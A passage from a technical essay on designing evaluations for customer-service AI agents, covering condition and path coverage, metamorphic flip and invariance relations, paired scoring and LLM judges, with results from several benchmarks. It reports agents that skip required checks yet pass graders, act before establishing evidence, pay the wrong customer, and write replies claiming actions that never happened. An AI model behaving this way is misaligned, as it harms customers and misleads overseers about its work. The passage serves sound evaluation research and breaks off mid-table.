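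At the desk with overrides, the designer can test ownership with either another customer's recent order or another customer's late order with an override. The second differs from the customer's own late order with an override only in ownership. Without overrides, each condition has only one possible pair, so the designer has no such choice. If one of the five variants is impossible, the designer has to grade the check it tests from the trajectory or explain why that check can't affect the result.

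### Checks that reveal several conditions

MC/DC counts conditions, not the lookups an agent makes to check them, and one lookup can reveal several conditions. At the refund desk, the agent learns both who bought the lamp and when by opening the order record. A condition can also need two lookups. To confirm ownership, the agent has to compare the order record with the customer record.

If the designer only wants to know whether the agent makes each lookup, fewer variants may be enough. Suppose the agent must open the customer record, the order record, the policy and the refund record. An order that belongs to another customer makes the first two lookups decisive, because the agent needs both records to compare the names. A final-sale item makes the policy lookup decisive, and an earlier refund makes the refund record lookup decisive. Together with the valid order, these make four variants,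 without a late order.

An agent could pass all four variants in this smaller set by opening the order record and comparing the names, while ignoring the date. It would then refund late orders in deployment. The designer should therefore keep one variant for each condition, even if another variant already makes the same lookup decisive.

The difference is larger with tools that combine several checks. At Mohammadi's support desk, one expired order is enough to make the call to the eligibility tool decisive, even though the call also checks the item and the owner. The other ineligible orders mainly test whether the tool and the agent handle each reason for ineligibility correctly. The order with a restocking fee is still useful because it tests whether the agent uses both the verdict and the amount that the tool returns.

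### Rules about order

Combinations of true and false values don't test the order in which an agent makes its checks. Suppose the refund record contains bank details, so the policy tells the agent to confirm ownership before opening it. An agent that opens the record first and confirms ownership afterwards will still reach the correct final state in all 16 combinations, but when the order belongs to another customer, it will have read that customer's bank details.

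To test such rules, designers need path coverage, which requires a test for every route through the procedure. The grader also has to read the trajectory, because opening a record doesn't change the database.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, combine both kinds of coverage in a benchmark later renamed SOPBench. It has 663 tasks in banking, healthcare, a library, an online market and a motor vehicle department. Each task centres on an action such as booking a driving test, and a program encodes the constraints on that action in one of four basic forms, which can be nested:

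- **Single:** one condition must hold.
- **And:** several conditions must all hold.
- **Or:** at least one of several conditions must hold.
- **Chain:** several conditions must all hold, and the agent must verify them in a fixed order.

The benchmark generator varies which constraints hold, then has a language model write a matching request and starting database. Running the case in the test environment confirms its expected outcome. To book a driving test, for example, the user must be old enough, be eligible for the test and have chosen a valid time slot. The published illustration includes a case where all three constraints hold, one where only the slot is invalid and one where only eligibility fails. MC/DC needs these three cases and a fourth where only the age requirement fails.

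A chain is logically equivalent to a plain "and", so varying which conditions are true can't test whether the agent checks them in order. SOPBench tests this with a directed graph that links each action to the verifications it requires. A run passes only if the agent respects the constraints, reaches the correct database state and makes every required verification first. Li and colleagues added the graph because an agent might skip the procedure and guess correctly whether to act. Among the models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, the most common error was failing to follow the required routine, ahead of wrong decisions about whether to act and mismatched databases, so comparing only the databases would have missed many of the faults.

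*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) covers paths more directly. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, represents each customer-service procedure as a graph. Each point is a task, such as assessing an applicant's risk, and the arrows show what comes next. A search lists every path from start to finish, and a program sets the tool replies that determine the route for each one. On a path through loan approval, for example, the risk tool returns "acceptable". Two paths that split at one point can therefore act much like a state pair for the check made there.

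Listing every path is possible because these graphs contain no loops. If an agent can return to an earlier step, the number of paths has no limit, and the designer has to cap the number of repeats. For a procedure that stops as soon as the decision is clear, path coverage can require no more variants than MC/DC. The refund desk with four conditions that must all hold has five paths, one for a refund and one for each check that could end the case. With ownership, window and override, it has four paths, which match the four variants derived above.

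For each normal conversation, JourneyBench also builds one in which the customer doesn't provide some required information and one in which a tool fails. The expected sequence then leaves out every later call that the missing information or failed tool makes impossible. A run scores zero if the agent misses a call, adds one or changes the order. Otherwise, the score is the share of correct values in the agent's calls.

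When GPT-4o had the whole procedure in a single prompt, it scored 0.87 on normal conversations, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when information was missing. Balaji and colleagues found that agents with this kind of prompt often carried on despite the failure or the missing information. When GPT-4o got the procedure one step at a time, it scored the same on normal conversations, but 0.86 when a tool failed and 0.53 when information was missing. Testing only normal conversations would have shown no difference between the two designs for GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on those too, from 0.23 to 0.50.

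### Deleting rules to find out whether they matter

A designer can also test coverage by starting from the policy, deleting a rule and checking whether the correct answer changes. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) do this in *AppSci-Bench*, which tests how well models build agents for businesses. They check whether the expected answers follow from the policies that the models can learn about. A language model first lists the rules in the policy documents, supporting each with an exact quotation. For each case, a judge model then receives the rules, the facts and the expected answer. It decides whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or concerns something they don't mention, and it lists the rules the answer depends on.

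The researchers then remove those rules and ask the judge again, for up to three rounds. As a control, they remove the same number of rules at random. If the answer no longer follows without the listed rules but still follows without the random ones, it depends on the listed rules and not just on the amount of text.

The expected answer followed from the policy in 59 of 60 invoice reviews, 34 of 50 customer-call summaries and 28 of 50 contract reviews. The contract answers came from an existing dataset whose definitions were broader than the policy's, so an agent that applied the policy correctly could still lose marks. Srivastava and colleagues note that the judge sees the expected answer and may find a justification for it, and that the extracted list of rules may contain errors.

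A designer should remove one rule at a time to look for masking. For the lamp order that is 45 days old and already refunded, the correct decision changes only if both the window rule and the rule against second refunds are removed. This check needs no agent runs, so it is an easy first test for a large set of existing tasks. It doesn't cover the tools or the grader, so it can't replace the omission mutants.

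Researchers can apply the same deletion to the system they are evaluating. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) measures how often a compliance system changes its verdict when someone deletes, swaps or negates the governing rule while the case stays the same. The paper cautions that an unchanged verdict doesn't prove the system ignored the rule, since the verdict may be correct for other reasons. A variant that changes the facts gives clearer evidence, because the designer knows the correct decision has changed.

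Deleting rules from the grader one at a time shows which ones affect the scores. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, did this for the 35 strict rules that at least one run broke, keeping everything else fixed. Across six models, only three of the 35 deletions increased the number of passing runs for any model. Deleting a rule about summarising the policy before an authority check had the largest effect, raising Qwen3.6-plus from 18 passing runs to 24. For the other 32 rules, every run by those six models that broke the rule also failed for another reason.

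## Comparing an agent's behaviour across variants

Coverage criteria determine which variants a benchmark needs, but grading each variant separately can still overrate a careless agent. An agent that pays every refund, for example, gets full marks on every valid order. Comparing the agent's actions in two related variants shows whether they depend on what a required check reveals. Software testers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing and use it mainly when the right answer to a single case is hard to state.

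### Metamorphic testing

A tester may not know the square of a very long number, but the number and its negative must have the same square. If a program gives two different results, it has a fault, and the tester can find this out without calculating either square. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, uses this example to introduce metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication:

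$$R_i(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),f(x_2))$$

Here $f$ is the system under test, $x_1$ is the original input and $x_2$ is the changed one. $R_i$ is the relation between the inputs, and $R_o$ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. If $f$ squares its input, $R_i$ is $x_2=-x_1$ and $R_o$ is $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that violating the relation indicates a fault, because a correct system must satisfy it. But a faulty system can satisfy it too. For example, a program that returned 7 for every number would satisfy the relation for squares.

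T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report that went online in 2020. They used a test that the program had passed to build another, aimed at errors the first might have missed. Skipping a check on a valid order is one such error.

The method came to language systems much later. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 onwards and found no paper before 2018 that met their criteria. In 2020, two groups published closely related methods. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList tests language models' behaviour and includes invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the answer unchanged. Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer.

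Agent developers can use the method on requests that have no target state. Suppose the refund desk has thousands of old customer requests, and nobody has worked out the correct outcome for any of them. A designer can move the purchase date outside the refund window and require that an agent that refunded the original order doesn't refund the changed one. If the agent declined the original, the comparison gives no information, because there may have been another reason to refuse the refund.

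### Flip and invariance relations

Let $a(s)$ be the action an agent takes from starting state $s$. At the refund desk, the agent either pays the refund or hands the case to a human. A fact is decisive in a state if changing it alone changes the correct action. The purchase date is decisive for an otherwise valid order, but not for one that the shop has already refunded.

- **Flip relation:** if $s$ and $s'$ differ only in a decisive fact, then $a(s)\neq a(s')$.
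- **Invariance relation:** if $s$ and $s'$ differ only in an irrelevant fact, then $a(s)=a(s')$.

Only the action counts, so the agent may look things up in a different order in the two versions. An invariance relation can also change what the customer writes, as long as the change doesn't affect the correct action.

| Relation | Change | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | On the valid lamp order, the purchase date moves from 12 to 45 days ago | Pay before the change, hand over after it |
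| Flip | On an order the shop has already refunded, the earlier refund disappears from all records | Hand over before the change, pay after it |
| Invariance | On the valid lamp order, the purchase date moves from 12 to 20 days ago | Pay in both versions |
| Invariance | On an order 45 days old, the customer adds "I bought it two weeks ago" | Hand over in both versions |

Changing 12 days to 20 edits the same field as changing it to 45. An agent that keeps its decision at 20 days and changes it at 45 is probably applying the 30-day limit. An agent that reacts to any unfamiliar date may also change its decision at 20 days, which breaks the invariance relation. The customer's false claim can reveal an agent that trusts the message over the record.

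An agent that always pays and an agent that hands over every case both satisfy the two invariance relations, because their actions never change. Adding more invariance relations would not help, but both agents break both flip relations.

A flip relation checks only that the agent's action changes between two variants, so an agent that is always wrong can pass. For example, an agent that pays late orders and hands over recent ones changes its action exactly when it should, but takes the wrong action each time. Where the designer knows the correct action, the grader should therefore require it on each side. Paired success, defined earlier as the share of state pairs in which the agent passes both sides, does this.

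### What pairing adds

On state pairs whose sides need opposite actions, an agent that always acts, or always declines, passes half the sides and no pairs.

Now suppose the agent never looks at the state and acts with probability $p$ in each run. It passes the side that calls for action with probability $p$ and the other side with probability $1-p$. Its average over the two sides is

$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

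whatever the value of $p$. If the two runs are independent, it passes both sides with probability

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{4}-\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2\leq\frac{1}{4}$$

An agent that skips the check and acts at random passes both variants of a pair at most 25% of the time, and it reaches that maximum when it acts half the time. Grading each variant separately would give the same agent 50%.

The limit also covers an agent that reads the request but never checks the records. It might pay polite customers more often than rude ones. Both sides of a state pair have the same instruction, so $p$ is the same on both sides of a pair, even if it varies between pairs. The average of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs is still at most a quarter.

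If the grader required only that the two actions differ, the same agent would pass with probability $2p(1-p)$, which can be as high as 1/2. In half of those passes, the actions would differ in the wrong direction.

An agent can beat the limit by luck on a small set. With eight separate pairs and $p=1/2$, it has about an 11% chance of passing four or more. Sharing a variant between pairs also makes a perfect score more likely by chance. The refund desk's four pairs all include the valid lamp order. If the agent runs each of the five variants once, it passes all four pairs with probability $p(1-p)^4$, which peaks at about 8% when $p=1/5$. Running the valid order separately for each pair lowers the maximum to $(1/4)^4$, or 0.4%.

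A score well above a quarter is evidence that the agent uses the state. Of the 15 models that Wang and colleagues tested on NFTBench, 11 scored above a quarter. A lower score doesn't prove that the agent ignores the state, since an agent can look up the decisive fact and then fail to finish the task.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

Results from SciValidityBench show how far a relation score can diverge from correctness. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) introduces this benchmark, which tests whether language models use scientific results only in ways that the experiment's history permits. For example, a result of p = 0.03 can support a confirmatory claim if the researcher fixed the outcome and the stopping rule in advance, but it is only exploratory if the researcher looked at twenty outcomes and reported the one that crossed the threshold.

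The model reads a generated history and chooses an action from a fixed list, and a program works out which action is valid. Each of the 64 task templates has a paired version that changes only one recorded value. In one flip pair, the researcher sees the outcome after locking the analysis plan in one version and before locking it in the other, so the valid action changes from confirmatory to exploratory. The benchmark's sunk-cost pairs, which are invariance pairs, change how much a team has already spent on a project but not the future payoffs, so the choice of project should stay the same.

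Pan and Chen measured two things separately. Relation accuracy is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ or match as required. The other measure is the share of pairs in which both answers are valid. The table gives results for one input format, in which a program has extracted the facts that govern the decision and listed them as plain records. Each model answered 640 pairs.

| Model | Valid in the original version | Relation accuracy | Valid in both versions |
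|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61% | 44% | 33% |

On the 80 sunk-cost pairs, Phi-3.5-mini had perfect relation accuracy because it never changed its answer when the past spending changed. But in half the pairs, it chose the wrong project both times. A model that always picked the same option would get the same scores if that option were valid half the time. Pan and Chen therefore caution that the relation score on these pairs doesn't establish correct use of the state.

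Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern on the pairs about seeing an outcome too early, where the answer should change between versions. Its answers were valid in 51% of the original versions, but it satisfied the relation in only one of 80 pairs. This is almost exactly what the derivation predicts for a fixed action, which gets half of the individual answers right but hardly any pairs. The failure depended partly on presentation, since Mistral satisfied the relation in 39% of these pairs when it received the same facts as a structured ledger.

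A model might also change its answer in response to any edit, relevant or not. To test for this, Pan and Chen damaged the part of the record that governs the decision, then either restored it or made the same type of edit somewhere irrelevant. Restoring that part raised the share of valid decisions by 27 percentage points more than the irrelevant edit did for Qwen, 33 for Gemma and 15 for Mistral. There was no real difference for Phi. For the refund desk, the change from 12 to 20 days is a simpler control of the same type.

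SciValidityBench gives models the history in the prompt, so its pairs test whether a model uses a fact, not whether it looks the fact up. An agent at the refund desk could fail a flip pair because it never opened the order record or because it opened the record and ignored the date, and the designer would have to read the trajectory to tell which.

### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Most relations that researchers have applied to language models are invariance relations. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, and the most common requirement was that the output stay equivalent. Agent testing has followed the same pattern. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents that book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and process shop orders. Its relations compare end states, so a reworded request must still lead to a state that meets the original goal, whatever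 the agent writes or does on the way.

The benchmark has 20 tasks. Light rewording replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements, while heavier rewording also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 (88.1%) with the heavier rewording. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Both models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

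Tests that only reword a task can reveal that an agent is fragile, but they may not catch an agent that skips a required check. In one sample task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the database lists one flight priced at 500 followed by another at 300. An agent that booked the last flight without comparing prices would pass the original task and could pass every rewording of it. Swapping the two prices would create a flip relation, because the correct choice would become the first flight, and this agent would fail.

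ReliabilityBench also injects faults into the tools, including timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies and outdated data. In the main experiment, half the runs had a fault rate of about 15–20% per tool call. These runs also test invariance, since the agent should reach the same goal despite the fault. In a separate test of individual fault types, agents passed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies, 75 with rate limits and 77 with a mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the gap between rate limits and the mixture is only two runs.

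The timeouts also can't expose an agent that repeats an action without checking whether it worked. In the published algorithm, a timeout replaces the tool call, so the action never takes effect and retrying is always safe. AGIBenchmark's inconclusive replies can expose this habit because the action has already taken effect in one of the two versions.

### False alarms and missed faults

A test can report a broken relation when the system has done nothing wrong. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from LLMORPH, a tool that applies metamorphic relations to language models. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example in which GPT-4o read that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which geological features glaciers formed. It replied "unknown", which is correct because the text doesn't include the answer. After the tool added random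 spaces to the input, GPT-4o replied "cirque". The tool reported a fault without being given the correct answer.

In the main study, Cho and colleagues used 36 relations to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on answering questions, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related. The relation being tested failed in 18% of 561,267 test groups, each made up of an original input and its changed versions. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 80% by relation. The researchers read more than 900 of the reported violations and judged about 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

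The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. One relation introduces a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false alarms came from the similarity score the tool used to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. The tool sometimes treated "unknown" and a paraphrase of it as different answers.

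Comparing database states removes most of the second problem for agents, since an $80 refund on the same order produces the same state however the agent words its reply. Faulty changes remain a risk. For example, a designer might change the lamp's colour from white to red as an irrelevant detail, without noticing that the shop sells red lamps as final-sale items. The designer can catch such mistakes by running the reference procedure on both variants. It should take the same action on both for an invariance relation and different actions for a flip relation.

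Relations also miss faults. Cho and colleagues had labelled answers for the original inputs, so they could compare the relations with the labels. In about 27% of the test groups, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, while in about 10% the original answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, and some of those failures were real faults that the labels could not reveal. For agents, relations are most useful alongside graded endings or where none exist.

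### Random variation between runs

Agents can behave differently on repeated runs of the same task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Zheng and colleagues note that differences in software and hardware can also change a model's output, even when it always picks the most probable next word. In an agent benchmark, the simulated customer adds more variation.

This variation can look like a broken invariance relation. Suppose an agent pays the valid lamp order in a share $q$ of its runs. Two runs of the identical task end in different actions with probability

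$$2q(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 90%, this comes to 18%. If a designer rewords the customer's message and compares 100 pairs of runs, about 18 pairs would disagree even if the wording had no effect. Finding 20 disagreements therefore does not show that the wording affected a fifth of the pairs.

The control is to rerun the unchanged task and count how often the results differ. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 science problems using eight relations. One of these, "identity", left the problem unchanged to give a baseline for changes caused by chance. The researchers ran each version of each problem only once, with a setting that lets the model's replies vary, and they acknowledge that a single run doesn't capture the full range of a model's behaviour. With one run per version, the baseline can show how much scores vary across the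 whole set, but not whether a particular rewording caused a particular failure.

Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing test groups nine times on the same inputs, for ten runs in all. The relation failed in all ten runs for 28% of the groups and in at least six for 62%. They conclude that random variation isn't a major concern, but in the other 38% the relation held at least as often as it failed, so a single failed comparison is weak evidence about any one case. They also didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another run.

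Repeating a test doesn't correct a badly designed relation. Among the violations that people had checked, 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. For example, a misspelling that makes a question unreadable does so in every run. The designer therefore needs to validate the change with the reference procedure and measure the variation with repeated runs.

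Random variation can also make an agent appear to obey a flip relation. An agent that never looks at the date and pays at random half the time will act differently on the two versions in half of all comparisons. By running each version several times, the designer can compare how often the agent pays in each. Suppose one agent pays the valid order in nine runs out of ten and the late order in one out of ten, while another pays each in five out of ten. The first agent still makes mistakes, but the date clearly affects its action. The second agent's runs show no sign that the date matters.

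For an invariance relation, the difference in payment rates should be no larger than the difference between two batches of the unchanged task. Small differences take many runs to detect. The designer should alternate runs of the two versions instead of finishing one version before starting the other, so that an update to the model partway through affects both equally.

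## What the grader must be able to see

Comparing runs across variants works only if the grader examines the part where the runs differ. Suppose that in one variant the lamp order belongs to another customer. An agent that skips the ownership check pays the $80 and then hands the case to a human. If the target state for this variant requires only a record of the handover, the grader won't check the payment, and the run will pass even though the agent paid the wrong person.

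### Grading the end, the changes or the whole run

Wang and colleagues measured what different graders miss by grading the same NFTBench runs in three ways. Final-state grading checks whether the goal holds at the end and whether the agent chose the right ending. Start-to-end grading also compares the final state with the starting state, so it can reject runs with side effects. Full-trajectory grading replays every transaction and applies the task's rules throughout.

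The researchers made 1,357 faulty runs by altering the reference solutions to the 213 test tasks. The table shows how many of them each grader caught.

| Change to the correct run | Faulty runs | Final state | Start to end | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asset leaves an account when it shouldn't | 285 | 6 | 285 | 285 |
| The agent grants a permission, then withdraws it | 254 | 0 | 15 | 254 |
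| The agent acts before asking the user | 13 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| A transaction or signature comes from a forbidden account | 235 | 0 | 233 | 235 |
| The record of the run contains a forged transaction or omits one | 570 | 12 | 570 | 570 |

Grading that compared only the start and end states missed 239 of the 254 runs in which the agent granted a permission and later withdrew it, because the permissions were the same at both points. The holder could have taken the token while the permission lasted. Lookups pose the same problem. An agent that reads a stranger's bank details before confirming ownership, as in the earlier example, leaves no trace in the database.

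Of the faulty runs, an agent could produce only the 552 in the first three rows. The researchers injected the other 805 directly into the grader's input, using altered records or accounts that the tools block. Of the 552, final-state grading caught 1%, start-to-end grading caught 57% and full-trajectory grading caught all of them. The perfect score is partly by design, because the faults break rules that the full grader enforces. The full grader also accepted all 366 altered runs that still met the task's requirements, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

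The difference was much smaller on real runs. Of the 3,195 runs by the 15 models, final-state grading passed 63 that the full grader failed, and 43 of those failed because of forbidden permissions. Start-to-end grading passed 23 runs that the full grader failed. In 16 of these, the agent carried out part of a request that the user wanted done completely or not at all. Final-state grading missed some serious faults, but it raised no model's overall score by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and swapped only two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

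Like start-to-end grading, the τ-bench grader would catch an unexpected payment, because it compares the whole final database with a target. A shorter list of assertions written for each variant could miss that payment. At the refund desk, every variant's target should cover both the refund record and the handover record, even when the designer expects only one to change.

### Judges that read only the reply

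Some developers use a language model as the grader and give it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Such a judge can't detect a skipped check if the agent would have written the same reply after doing the check. Mohammadi tested this on the support-desk runs with injected faults described earlier, using Qwen2.5 14B as the judge. Four of the six fault types, including the deleted eligibility check, leave the reply identical to that in the correct run. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

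These figures are the judge's recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags. The judge flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, because it was reading the same text, so the figures don't show that it could detect the faults. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 correct refusals of a second refund, but none of the other 50 correct runs. Mohammadi had deleted the eligibility check only in cases where a refund was due. The judge tended to flag those cases whether or not the check had been deleted, which is why its recall for deleted checks was 74%. When Mohammadi reran the judge with the same prompts on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%.

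Mohammadi therefore recommends paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Let $x_i$ be a faulty run, $x_i^0$ the correct run behind it, and $f$ a function that is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ pairs,

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-f(x_i^0)\right)$$

A judge that flags every faulty run and no correct ones scores 1, while one that flags every run scores 0 despite its 100% recall.

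Paired discrimination is closely related to the definition of a decisive check. If $x_i$ is an omission mutant and $x_i^0$ is the reference run in the same variant, the difference inside the brackets is 1 exactly when the reference run passes and the mutant fails. A designer who has already run the mutants can therefore compute paired discrimination for any grader without doing more runs.

| Grader | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
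|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| The desk's rule checker | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |

The 8B model would be the best judge in the table by recall alone, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Subtracting the second column from the first doesn't solve the problem either. For the judge that read only the reply, the difference is 28 percentage points, while its paired discrimination is 0.16. This judge tended to flag refunds, and the faulty runs included more of them than the correct runs did, an imbalance that pairing removes.

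Separating faults by whether they changed the final outcome can also mislead. The judge that read only the reply flagged 84% of the faults that changed the outcome (paired discrimination of 0.39) and 45% of those that didn't (0.05). All of that discrimination came from the two fault types that altered the reply.

When given every step and told to check each one, the 14B model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. A hundred correct runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were faulty, a judge with that false-alarm rate would be right about only 55% of the runs it flagged.

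The grader's instructions also affected its score. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the same model, shown every step, scored 1.00 when told to check each one and 0.69 when asked only whether the reply was acceptable. Even with the second instruction, it caught every refund that the agent had paid without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. Most of the faults it missed were policy lookups that the agent had replaced with a useless call.

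Judges that read the steps can also miss false claims in the reply. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply. The step-checking judge caught the promise of an apology voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed a subscription cancellation that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge checked all six steps and reported no fault. Designers who need both the steps and the reply checked should probably ask about each separately, although Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of the reply.

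Injected faults can be easier to detect than real ones. When Mohammadi reran the step-checking judge, it caught 44 of 50 injected early stops. A real agent at the same desk produced 13 faulty runs, all of them also early stops, and the judge caught only six. In the seven it missed, the agent had written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

### Whether procedure should affect the grade

Researchers disagree about how much the steps an agent takes should count toward its grade. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* argues for grading results. ThinkingBox is a test environment with 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support. In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent passes if the final records match a target state in which the booking contains the request and the support ticket is solved.

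Microsoft contrasts this with a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order, starting with the booking and then the customer's profile. That test would fail an agent that opened the support ticket first, skipped an unnecessary profile lookup or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, even if the guest got what they asked for. The agent should also tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. No database field records whether it did, so a judge model answers one yes-or-no question about the reply.

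*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) reports that 30 of the 507 tasks include such questions. The questions cover disclosures, confidentiality and whether the reply agrees with what the agent did. While building the benchmark, the researchers removed tasks whose grading depended on the sequence of tool calls.

The weak point is deciding which lookups are unnecessary. If the hotel's policy required the agent to confirm the guest's identity from the profile, skipping that check would be a lapse, but comparing the final records would reveal it only in a task where the identity didn't match. The same applies to another ThinkingBox scenario, in which the agent should verify an employee's role and approvals before granting access to an application.

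Mohammadi's rule requiring a fixed order of tool calls shows how the opposite approach can fail. It flagged 27 real-agent runs that the desk's ordinary checker passed, but in ten of them the agent had only made extra calls, such as handing the case over twice. A more lenient version of the rule allowed extra calls and still flagged the other 17, which were the runs mentioned earlier where the agent handed the case over without an eligibility check.

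Even those 17 are debatable. Under the desk's procedure, the agent must confirm eligibility before moving any money, and a handover moves none. But the agent must also escalate when the customer isn't eligible, and it couldn't have known that without the check. A designer who wants to count these runs as failures should first make the instruction explicit.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, grade procedure without prescribing a route. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases, including refunds, document handling and healthcare operations. For each action that changes something, the designers list the facts that the agent must establish first. Writing $\mathcal{R}(a)$ for the list for action $a$, they define

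$$\text{Supported}(a)\iff \text{every } r\in\mathcal{R}(a)\text{ is established before } a$$

The agent can gather the facts in any order. A program records where each fact came from and which person, order or charge it describes. If the agent must refund a duplicate charge of $49.99, reading that amount on a different charge doesn't count. The run fails if the agent pays before it has established the facts, even if the payment is correct.

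The same rule applies when the agent should decline to act. In 175 cases, the agent passes only if it investigates before declining. An agent that declines immediately reaches the right final state but fails. Across ten combinations of models and agent software, agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22% to 63% of these cases.

In another 131 cases, agents should take exactly one action. They acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act. Once they had all the evidence, they carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. The main weakness in these cases was in checking, and a grader that scored only correct payments would often miss it.

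Lin and colleagues also tested whether acting early could matter when the facts changed. They made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents still acted in 47% to 54% of completed runs, without the record that justified the action. This supports grading the evidence as well as the result.

However, SafeActBench doesn't tell agents which facts to establish, so an agent may fail, as on NFTBench, because it didn't realise it needed a fact. That is a reasonable test of judgment, but it goes beyond required checks in the sense used here.

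*CXBench* separates the two questions by giving each run an outcome verdict and a process verdict. Its 120 tasks cover six fields, including banking, healthcare and insurance. In one task, a customer calls a bank to dispute a transaction. If the bank requires written confirmation, a US rule called Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. Two agents can file identical disputes, but an agent that leaves out this notice fails on process.

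The designers wrote 53 rule cards, each linking a legal requirement to the evidence a recorded conversation should contain. A program checks matters such as order and tool permissions, and a judge model checks the meaning of what the agent wrote. Seven models produced 840 runs, of which 582 (69%) passed on outcome. 116 runs (14%) passed on both outcome and process, so 80% of the runs that passed on outcome failed on process. In banking, 94% of runs passed on outcome and 6% passed on both.

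These results depend heavily on the judge, which alone objected to 329 of the 466 runs that passed on outcome but failed on process. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The reported error rates imply that the judge wrongly passed ten runs and wrongly failed four, so its errors didn't exaggerate the number of failures in that sample. But the designers had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so agreement may be lower on new runs. The reviewer was also a software engineer, not a lawyer.

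Process scores also depend on which rules the designer includes. Normally, the *CXBench* software submits a request after the customer confirms the draft. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, it passed both verdicts in 0.8% of tasks. The researchers then regraded the same recordings without the checks specific to direct submission, and the figure rose to 18.3%, close to the 20.8% in the normal mode. A reader who saw only the 0.8% figure might conclude that letting the agent submit requests had made it far less careful.

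None of these approaches requires one fixed sequence of calls, and Microsoft accepts that tool calls matter when a task requires or forbids a specific action. They disagree mainly about how to grade an agent that skips a required check when the condition it should have checked was true. For most checks of facts in the environment, a designer can avoid settling this by adding a variant where the condition is false and grading the result. Agents can still choose their own route, but those that habitually skip the check fail the variant.

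The grader still needs a rule about procedure when no variant of the task makes skipping the check change the result. The rule should state which step must come before which action, such as "read the order's owner before opening its refund record", and leave the rest of the procedure to the agent. Reporting violations of the rule separately from the task's outcome, as *CXBench* does, lets readers distinguish an agent that paid the wrong person from one that paid the right person without checking first.

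### Disclosures, consent and other duties without a record

Changing the database can't make every required step affect the result. Suppose the refund desk must tell the customer about a $12 restocking fee and get agreement before paying the refund. An agent that skips this conversation can leave the same records as one that has it, however the designer alters the order. The designer has to change the customer's behaviour instead, or grade the conversation directly.

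| Duty | Simulated customer's reaction | Rule or question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
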